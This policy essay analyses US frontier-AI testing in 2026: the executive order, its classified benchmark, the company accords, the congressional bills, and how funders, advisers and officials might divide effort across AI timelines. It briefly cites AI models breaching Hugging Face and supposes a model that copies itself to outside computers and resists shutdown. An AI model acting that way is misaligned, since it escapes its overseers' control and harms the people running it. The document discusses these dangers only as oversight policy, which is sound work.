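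The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd gap, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall copies of an open one.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That timing suits checks on a finished product, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. If the critical period begins when AI automates AI research inside a company, a review shortly before release could come too late. The EU's AI Act may have the same weakness.

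The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. Even the companies involved had to rely partly on memory, because officials would not let them scan or photograph the final version. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that it does not classify the framework.

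A detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to the test, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret but not to hide who has to be tested. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether their models are likely to be covered.

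### Voluntary on paper

Section 3 of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models, but the government can still restrict models under other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to suspend public access to them.

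OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 two weeks later. At the government's request, it limited the launch to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime, since companies now know what may follow if they decline a request.

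*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which is probably right. But without a licensing law that specifies which models need approval, what they have to pass and how a company can appeal, developers have to guess what officials want, and officials can ask for a great deal from one company and nothing from its rival. Companies' desire to please the government may make the framework more effective than its text suggests for as long as the administration cares about testing.

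### The accord and the task force

In September Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly disclose what their unreleased models had done in the real world, even though OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face in July. On 29 September Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

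Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work, and commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its scope is therefore broader than the order's threshold, which covers only hacking. The task force also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

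The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

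California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, so the accord brings in auditors at about the same time as the bill would have. But the pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still release its next model before the audit is finished.

### What the order is worth before and after January 2029

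| Question | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| How long did it take to adopt? | About five weeks from the first reported briefings of companies |
| When did its duties begin to bind? | On agencies, at once, with deadlines of 30 and 60 days; on developers, never, though the framework was ready within about nine weeks |
| What ended or weakened it? | Nothing has ended it; officials shortened the review window before Trump signed it and left open models out of the framework |
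| What remained in December 2026? | The order itself, a classified benchmark, a review process and a set of company pledges |

If the critical period comes in 2027 or 2028, the order will already have been adopted and no change of president will be due. Trump could still revoke it, but adoption and survival are both close to 1 in the formula. The order's value then depends almost entirely on its effect, *e*, which is reduced by the lack of a binding duty. A developer has the most reason to skip or shorten the review when it finds something alarming in its own model or is racing a rival to release.

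The order could also disappear after January 2029. Research on earlier orders suggests that one both parties accept has about an 85% chance of surviving, and the worked example used 30% for a contested one. This order probably falls in between. Democrats have mainly complained that the scheme is weak and secretive, and a Democratic president might replace it with something stronger. A Republican successor might share the view Trump expressed in mid-September, when he called warnings about AI wiping out humanity a "hoax".

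Suppose that compulsory testing would do 1 unit of good in the critical period and voluntary testing would do 0.4. Suppose also that the order has a 50% chance of surviving the next inauguration and a statute has a 95% chance. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the statutes have passed and taken effect in time.

| Policy in force | Critical period before January 2029 | Critical period after January 2029 |
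|---|---|---|
| Order alone | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Statute that keeps testing voluntary | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Statute that makes testing compulsory | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Writing the existing scheme into law adds nothing in the early case and 0.18 in the late one, while making it compulsory adds 0.60 and 0.75. Advocates who want Congress to codify the order should therefore care more about what the statute requires than about having one. Compulsion would add less in the early case if the threat of export controls already makes companies cooperate. For example, if voluntary testing is worth 0.8 while Trump is in office, compulsion adds only 0.20 before 2029.

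### How long voluntary rules take to harden

Supporters of the order sometimes describe it as a first step towards binding law. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) tests this view against two Obama administration initiatives, one on cybersecurity and one on privacy.

The successful one is the Cybersecurity Framework written by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. It began as voluntary guidance and gave organisations a common vocabulary and a flexible way to manage cyberattack risk.

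| Date | Step | Time since the first order |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Obama orders NIST to develop the framework | None |
| February 2014 | NIST publishes it | 1 year |
| December 2014 | Congress writes NIST's role into statute but keeps the framework voluntary | 1 year 10 months |
| 2016 | Annual audits of federal agencies start to follow the framework's structure | About 3 years |
| May 2017 | Trump orders agencies to use it | 4 years 3 months |
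| August 2018 | Ohio gives companies that follow such standards a defence in lawsuits over data breaches | 5 years 6 months |

Liu argues that the change worked because the government made the framework compulsory only for organisations it already controlled. An existing statute required each agency to have an information security official and undergo a yearly audit, so nobody had to create new posts. In 2017 agencies had 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and the White House budget office could flag or cut the technology budgets of those that did badly. Procurement rules then extended the framework to contractors, and other companies copied the government's suppliers. The framework is still voluntary for private companies in general.

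The government could not make Facebook follow the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights by threatening its budget, as it could with an agency. Obama published it in February 2012 as a voluntary code of seven rights over personal data, and promised to work with Congress to make it law. His administration released a draft bill three years later. Industry called the bill a barrier to innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No one in Congress sponsored or formally introduced it.

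Liu thinks AI testing is closer to the cybersecurity case, because the government buys a lot of AI and developers value its contracts for the reputation they bring. That is a fair point about leverage, but the 2017 mandate covered how agencies protect their own systems. A testing mandate would regulate what private companies do before they release a product to everyone, which is closer to the privacy bill. Procurement pressure can also fail. The Pentagon has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a supply chain risk, and the company has not simply given way.

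Even if AI testing became mandatory as quickly as the Cybersecurity Framework did, federal agencies would not face a mandate until about September 2030. For someone who expects the critical period in 2027, that would be too late to help.

It does not have to take that long. NIST published the framework in the first of the four years, and a president could have required agencies to use it sooner. Trump could make testing a condition of federal AI contracts within months. But he or a successor could drop the condition just as fast, so the order would be stronger but not much more durable.

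### The bills in Congress

In April 2024, senators from both parties introduced a bill to give the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, a legal basis. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The draft Great American AI Act proposed a statute again in June 2026. A statute would prevent an administration from closing CAISI with a memo, and would protect the staff and methods that any later testing law would need. It would not by itself require developers to submit models for testing.

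Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to make testing mandatory. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test for loss of control and other dangers, and bar companies from deploying advanced systems without taking part. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted to "firm it up". The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and a year later it still had no clear path to a vote.

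In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require that powerful frontier models have a way to be shut down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill would fill a gap in both Biden's and Trump's orders, neither of which gave officials the power to act on a bad test result. A shutdown order would work best on a model that runs only on its developer's machines, and would do little about copies already stolen or published.

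Industry warnings in September did not end the deadlock. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could "self-police", and Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch law and any weak federal standard that overrode the states. Roll Call found that neither party had united behind a plan and that some members doubted whether Congress needed to act.

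### What the midterms change

The pending bills lapse on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The main change is that Democrats will set the agenda. Cantwell, who wants independent testing and strong federal standards, would normally chair the Commerce Committee, and Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. They can also attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills that Trump would find politically difficult to veto.

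They can't legislate alone, because of the filibuster and Trump's veto. Until January 2029, a testing statute therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. The easiest version to pass may be one that writes his voluntary framework into law, as Congress did with the Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, but based on the figures above, that version has the least value.

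Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature or 60 Senate votes. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to examine the Anthropic export controls and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, and says the new Congress should do so if the old one won't. A committee chair could demand the unpublished framework in January and issue subpoenas if officials refuse. The administration could resist, and a court fight might last for years, but companies that have seen the framework could be questioned much sooner.

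### Should testing depend on a willing president?

The case for taking oversight out of the president's hands is that a president could revoke the order, or leave it in force and stop asking for models. Trump's position has also changed quickly. Within three weeks in September and October 2026, he went from calling the danger a hoax to signing a safety accord and setting up a task force. Those changes happened to favour testing, but nothing in the order would prevent a reversal.

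A president could also use it selectively. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which an administration gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back one company's release while letting a competitor go ahead. Secret rules would make such favouritism hard to detect. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override.

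The objection to legislating is that it is slower. The administration had a working framework about three months after its first briefings, while Congress has spent more than two and a half years working on a legal basis for a testing centre that almost nobody opposed in principle. Officials can also revise a classified threshold as soon as models change, which is harder when the threshold is set in statute.

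A statute wouldn't guarantee that the executive carries it out either. If Congress wrote CAISI into law, the centre would still be part of the Commerce Department, which left the AI Diffusion Rule on the books for eighteen months without enforcing it. A hostile president could leave the centre short of staff or appoint a director who tests very little. A law is harder to neglect if it places duties directly on developers and lets someone other than the president enforce them, such as state attorneys general. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act takes a smaller step in this direction by requiring Commerce to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

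In 2023 advocates argued over whether to pursue an order or a statute. Now that the order exists, pursuing a statute no longer means giving up the faster option. The main drawback is that it takes effort from people who could be improving the order. On a short timeline those people can probably do more by pressing for earlier access to models, a wider range of tests and published rules, all of which the administration could grant without Congress. The case for a statute is much stronger if the critical period comes after January 2029, provided the statute makes testing compulsory. Trahan makes a related argument for her own bill, saying AI safety belongs in the Commerce Department, where the public can see it, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

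## Dividing effort when the timeline is uncertain

Someone deciding whether to improve Trump's testing order or to push for a statute has to judge how much weight to give each timeline. Funders, congressional staff and officials all face that choice, but the best division of effort depends on the resources each has.

### An early plan for AI before and after 2030

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace published a post on which strategies would suit AGI arriving before 2030 and which would suit a later arrival. Campos, who supplied the ideas, gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030. By a strong effect he meant something like forcing developers to keep their most advanced models cut off from the outside world during training.

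His main reason was the time government action would take. He expected the US government to act on catastrophic risk only with strong public support, and changing public opinion that much would probably take more than seven years. Companies looked easier to influence. Fewer than 15 were trying to build AGI, so each researcher or manager whom advocates persuaded could make a real difference. On longer timelines, he expected many more companies and some governments to join the race, which would make it less useful to work with individual companies and more useful to work with governments.

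One commenter disliked the idea of having "a timeline" at all. Moving a median forecast by two years changes the chance that AGI arrives by any given date by only a few percentage points, so people with different medians should often choose similar strategies. The commenter also feared that risky plans look good only to people who are overconfident about the date. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for the whole range of possible dates, but thought people in AI governance were generally too cautious.

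Another commenter doubted that companies would adopt costly safety measures just because activists asked them to, and thought companies do so when a powerful state requires it or makes it a condition of selling in its market. A third expected governments to move quickly if AI suddenly became more capable or caused an incident, and wanted people who understood the risks to be in government before then.

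Campos's forecast has held up so far, though it concerns a world with AGI before 2030 and can't be settled yet. No government has made developers isolate their models during training. The closest measure is probably the export controls of June 2026, which made Anthropic suspend public access to two models, but those models were already finished. His reasoning has held up less well, because governments acted much sooner than he expected, though with weaker measures. Biden signed his executive order within a year of ChatGPT's release, and EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models six weeks later.

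The evidence on companies doesn't clearly favor either side. Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, as Campos would have hoped. But xAI's thin framework shows how little a reluctant company will do when the law sets no minimum, which supports the commenter.

### Reasons to favour one timeline or the other

One argument for concentrating on short timelines, discussed with the worked example, is that fewer people are prepared for early AI. Another is that today's companies and technology are a better guide to early AI than to AI that arrives later. The first argument is weaker than it was in 2022. By late 2026 the White House and the leading developers were all debating how to control very powerful AI, so one more person working on the problem adds less.

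A third argument depends on how dangerous each timeline is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may still think that much of the risk comes from AI arriving unusually early, before anyone is ready, which is a reason to prepare for an early arrival. But people who think catastrophe is almost certain on a short timeline may do more good by preparing for a later arrival, where their work has a chance of succeeding.

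Switching from short-timeline to long-timeline work is also easier than the reverse. A team that worked on emergency measures can turn to slower projects if 2028 passes without very powerful AI, but a team that spent those years on a slow project can't recover the time if such AI arrives in 2027.

That argument has a limit, because some slow projects can't be hurried later. A treaty, a political movement or a new research field develops in stages that have to happen in order. If nobody starts until the short timelines have been ruled out, the results may come too late even for a critical period in 2035.

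The more likely it is that the critical period comes before January 2029, the more an advocate gains from knowing Republicans in the current administration. On longer timelines, a Democratic president is about as likely as a Republican one, so it makes more sense to build relationships in both parties.

### Forethought's estimate of leverage

In January 2026, Forethought tried to quantify some of these considerations. It defined leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in the chance of takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one, so preventing a takeover achieves less if people then end up under a dictatorship.

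The analysis compares three dates for fully automated AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, a leading American company will probably achieve it first, in a world much like today's, with no binding international agreement on very powerful AI. If it happens by 2035, institutions will have had a decade to get used to AI, though China may have taken the lead. If it happens by 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead, and progress after automation will probably be slower.

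Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, then estimated the chance of clearing four hurdles on each timeline, assuming no AI takeover. Each estimate also assumes success at the hurdles above it. Mia's estimate comes first in each cell.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
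| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Society reflects well and groups reach good compromises | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The bottom row is the product of the unrounded estimates. Forethought gives Mia's 2045 figure as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16, so the drop after 2035 is smaller than the note reports.

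The researchers' estimates of the future's absolute value differ by a factor of about four, mostly because Will thinks few people have good enough values. They agree more closely on its relative value under different timelines. Both think a future without takeover is worth more if AI research is automated by 2035 than by 2027, which is the source of the 30–50% adjustment against work on short timelines.

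Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well reduce risk enough on the 2027 timeline to make up for it, because they can start at once and fewer others will have had time to work on the problem. Money is harder to use quickly. An organisation can't turn tens of billions of dollars into trained staff within a year, but on a longer timeline it can grow steadily. It might also be able to use AI systems that do research about as well as humans, adding more as fast as it could pay for them. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent takeover to focus on timelines closer to 2035. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, it tentatively favours focusing on timelines longer than ten years.

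These results are fragile. The researchers describe several of their inputs as guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have led them to prioritize short timelines. The analysis is most useful as a warning against counting only the reduction in risk. Applying the 30–50% adjustment to the worked example raises the break-even chance of an early critical period from 32% to between 37% and 41%, a modest change compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

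### Planning for a wide spread of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long, because informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

Even forecasters known for short timelines have wide probability distributions. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. Ord divides that forecast by presidential term.

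| When the AI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

An adviser who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. On these figures, the statute in the worked example scores slightly higher than the order, 0.27 to 0.25. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its forecasts earlier, and even a small shift would reverse that result.

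Ord warns ministers not to use uncertainty as permission to believe the most convenient date. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because that may not happen until very powerful AI is almost here and only crude responses are left. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond insuring against early AI and are betting on it.

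Ord argues that slow projects can still be worth doing. A book needs about five years to have much influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without that risk. If it was much better than the writer's next-best option, it probably still is. Ord guesses that a project whose benefits arrive in five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time.

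The same arithmetic applies to a law, but the answer depends heavily on the forecast. Someone who accepts a median forecast of 2030 should expect a law that takes effect in 2031 to have at least a 50% chance of missing the critical period. The law might still be worth pursuing if it would do more than twice as much good as any faster option.

### Measures for any timeline

Some measures look useful whenever AI arrives. In *Import AI 405*, a March 2025 newsletter issue, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists four that he had been advocating: independent testing of AI models, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and better security at frontier developers. He calls these "no regret" actions, much as Dean Ball describes the policies he favours before the evidence is clearer.

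Clark thinks they would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027. A short timeline might justify much stricter security inside companies, compulsory testing before release, or public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. He worries that each would have serious downsides if powerful AI came later. Staff might find the security so unpleasant that companies abandoned it, and compulsory testing could provoke the kind of backlash that SB 1047 did.

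One of Clark's four measures, more chips and electricity, is less neutral than he suggests. It could bring the critical period forward, so people who want more time have a reason not to want it. The boundary between safe and risky proposals has also moved since he wrote. In November 2026 the head of his company called for compulsory testing.

Winter and Bullock (2026) propose the most ambitious plan of this kind in *Radical Optionality*. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, so as not to slow innovation, and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They argue that a programme with a 95% chance of wasting its money can still be worth funding if there is a real chance of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.

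Their proposals include:

- confidential reports from developers to the federal government, along with public safety plans and later independent audits
- legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law
- security standards to stop foreign governments stealing model weights
- a statute and more money for CAISI, plus a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency
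- definitions that an agency can update without a new law

Their example for the last of these is SB 1047, whose main duties covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Changing the $100 million threshold would have required another bill, whereas an agency could have changed it by rule.

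Winter and Bullock may understate the burden their measures would place on companies. They say Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The Commerce Department estimated that it would take each of 15 companies about 330 hours a year. Even that is a trivial amount of work for a frontier developer, so their argument still holds.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, reaches a similar conclusion from the record of 2022 to 2024. He thinks the AI safety institutes were the main success of those years, since they gained expertise and met much less opposition than binding rules did. In his view, advocates would have done better to fund and protect them than to push for early regulation. The US institute's later history mostly supports him. The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, and its staff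 were already testing frontier models when Trump's order called for a testing system in June 2026.

### Could governments use new capacity in time?

Winter and Bullock expect it to take years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write suitable legal powers. Companies can pay many times a government salary, and even the British institute, which has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, falls well short of what Winter and Bullock consider rational. If a programme of this size began in 2027 and took three years, it would be ready in 2030, in time for Ord's median of 2038 but after the current presidential term ends.

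Parts of it could be ready sooner. The US AI Safety Institute had agreements to test two developers' models within about a year of its announcement. New staff and better tools could therefore help by 2028, especially at an existing centre.

Legal power is the harder part. A well-staffed agency that discovers a dangerous model can't do much if it has no authority to stop the model's use. Both Biden's order and Trump's had this weakness. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could turn them against its opponents. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company. The danger is real, but omitting these powers leaves a gap in the government's authority on timelines too short to pass new laws.

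Rules that take effect only under stated conditions could fill some of that gap, and Winter and Bullock recommend them. Congress could pass a law in 2027 that lets officials suspend a model only if licensed testers find that it can, for example, copy itself to outside computers and resist being shut down. Most companies would face no new cost until then. Congress would debate the rule before the emergency, and the rule could bind companies within days of the finding. But lawmakers would have to describe the danger correctly in advance, and someone would have to be willing to declare that the condition had been met.

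The AI Futures Project's view that the US government could already make companies slow down is compatible with the claim that capacity takes years to build, because the two concern different policies. Officials need little expertise to order every company to stop large training runs, but a great deal to decide which models are safe enough to continue. In a crisis, a government without that expertise could only order every company to stop, and it might hesitate to do so because the order would cause so much harm.

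### What a company can do in six weeks

Companies can act faster than any government. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic was slowing down. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

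According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no safety incident prompted Anthropic's decision to pause pretraining. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment.

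Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, postponing training by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. That is half a day or less per week of postponement, because the company's other research and development continues in the meantime. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research. He estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

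The pause is worth more than a few days. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that protection will be in place for a critical period in 2027 and could last for years. A government would struggle to write a security rule in six weeks, let alone get companies to comply with it. But outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic does with the time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others thought that transferring staff was a big enough sacrifice to be convincing, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

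A company that slows down alone also risks losing ground. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because all the companies might prefer a slower race, yet each gains by continuing while its rivals wait. OpenAI paused training after its models breached Hugging Face in July, so developers will sometimes stop for a while, but they are unlikely to stop for long without some assurance that their rivals will stop too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that ad hoc slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

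Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei's hope that a leading company with good practices will get its rivals to improve theirs. He thinks that staying in the lead also drives everyone towards superintelligence, and that even the best company's practices are badly inadequate.

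These criticisms are good reasons not to rely on company action, but it still deserves attention. Anthropic's delay took effect without waiting for legislation, and voluntary practice can become law. Winter and Bullock observe that the state transparency laws essentially require documents that developers already produced voluntarily. Amodei wants Congress to do the same with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period and powers to control the pace of development. Advocates with access to a company can try out a rule there before asking a legislature to adopt it.

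### The cost of a failed warning

Arguments for quick action often rest on a claim that the danger is close, and advocates lose credibility if it isn't. Leicht compares this to the boy who cried wolf. Policy groups usually say that a risk is uncertain, but ministers and journalists remember the frightening scenario. His example is AI that helps people design pathogens. Some officials came to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence supported, and the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility when later tests found that AI's contribution was still limited.

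Early rules are also politically difficult because they burden companies immediately, while the public sees little benefit until the danger is real. Leicht thinks this gave opponents of SB 1047 time to organise, and that they will be more effective in the next fight. He accepts that his argument fails if AI goes from mild harm to catastrophe with no warning in between, because clearer evidence would then come too late.

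The worked example's values give a rough estimate of when an alarming campaign is worth the risk. Suppose the campaign raises the order's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points but lowers the statute's chance by 5 points if the critical period doesn't come before 2029. The campaign then gains 0.1 in the early case, while in the late case it gains 0.03 from the order and loses 0.095 from the statute. It does more good than harm only if the chance of an early critical period is above 39%.

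Advocates can avoid much of this harm. Most people hear a median of 2030 as a prediction for 2030, so Ord expects some critics to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that *AI 2027* was wrong, although it was meant as an illustration. Advocates can say instead that there is perhaps a one in three chance before 2029, and that a testing law would be worth having even if the chance were lower. Since the Hugging Face breach, they can also point to things AI has already done, which they couldn't do when Leicht wrote.

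### Is one policy right on every timeline?

Some campaigners think the attention to dates is a distraction. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that the risk has been too high for years and that an indefinite pause on frontier development is the right response however soon AI arrives. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for such a pause. If each new forecast changes someone's plan, she says, the plan is probably too fragile. She has seen people drop projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. In her view, they forget that a project can do good before it peaks.

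A campaign for a law can inform legislators, recruit allies and push companies to change early, even if the law itself comes too late. The strict calculation leaves out these benefits because it gives a law no credit before its duties become binding.

But even if a goal is right on every timeline, the best way to reach it can depend on the timeline. A reader who disagreed with Elmore pointed out that timing determines which administration will make the main decisions, and whether the people making them will remember what campaigners said in 2025. Campaigners for a pause still have to choose between an executive order, which could take effect soon but end in January 2029, and a treaty, which would last longer but might start too late.

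Another reader worried that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore replied that nobody can time this well, and that campaigns gain influence by making an idea familiar before a crisis. The study of land-conservation votes partly supports her, since many places that narrowly lost a first vote won a later one. The backlash against Biden's order supports the reader's worry. On balance, campaigning early looks safer than demanding a particular law early, because a public argument doesn't commit anyone to details that may prove wrong.

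People also disagree about whether a pause is right on any timeline, and better forecasts would not settle this. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants one as soon as possible, to gain time for an agreement with China.

### A split for a funder, an adviser and an official

The worked example has one winner because it covers only what a single advocate should do next. Someone with a large budget or several years of work to allocate should usually divide it, since the first grant or month spent on a neglected task tends to achieve more than the tenth. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, the best share of effort for each period is proportional to that period's probability multiplied by its leverage.

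The table below applies that rule, with a one-third chance each that the critical period comes before January 2029, between then and the end of 2038, or after that. These chances fall between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the expert panel's. The value of a future without takeover, based on Forethought's estimates, is 1 in the first period, 1.4 in the second and 0.85 in the third. The table also uses guesses for how much each person can reduce risk per unit of effort. Compared with the later periods, a funder can reduce risk by half as much in the first, a legislator's adviser by the same amount and an official by three times as much.

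| Who | Before 2029 | 2029 to 2038 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| Legislator's adviser | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| Official | 57% | 27% | 16% |

If the chance of an early critical period is put at 60%, and the rest is split equally among the later periods, the share of effort for the first period rises to 40% for the funder, 57% for the adviser and 80% for the official. Even then, all three should keep some effort for the later periods.

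A funder should spend the early share on people who can start at once, such as existing testing groups and security specialists. The largest share should go to work that takes a few years, including training auditors, drafting laws and supporting candidates for state office who may later reach Congress. Forethought suggests that outreach to students and stronger AI safety research in China help mainly if timelines are long, so they belong in the last share. Money, unlike time, can be saved, so a funder can also hold some back and redirect it as forecasts change.

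The one immediate opportunity for a legislator's adviser is to have committees request the unpublished testing framework as soon as the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most of the adviser's remaining time should go to a compulsory testing law that either starts early or takes effect when a model crosses a stated danger threshold. A finished draft is valuable even without the votes to pass it, since Congress may suddenly want one after an incident. For the longest timelines, the adviser should make sure an agency can update the law's definitions and resist any broad ban on state laws that offers little in return.

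An official can do the most before 2029, by using powers the government already has. That means getting access to models while companies are still using them internally, testing them for biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking, and agreeing in advance who will act on a bad result. The rest of the official's time should go to making this work survive a change of president, through published methods, permanent posts and formal rules. Any such rule should be final well before the inauguration, unlike the reporting rule that Biden's officials left as a draft.
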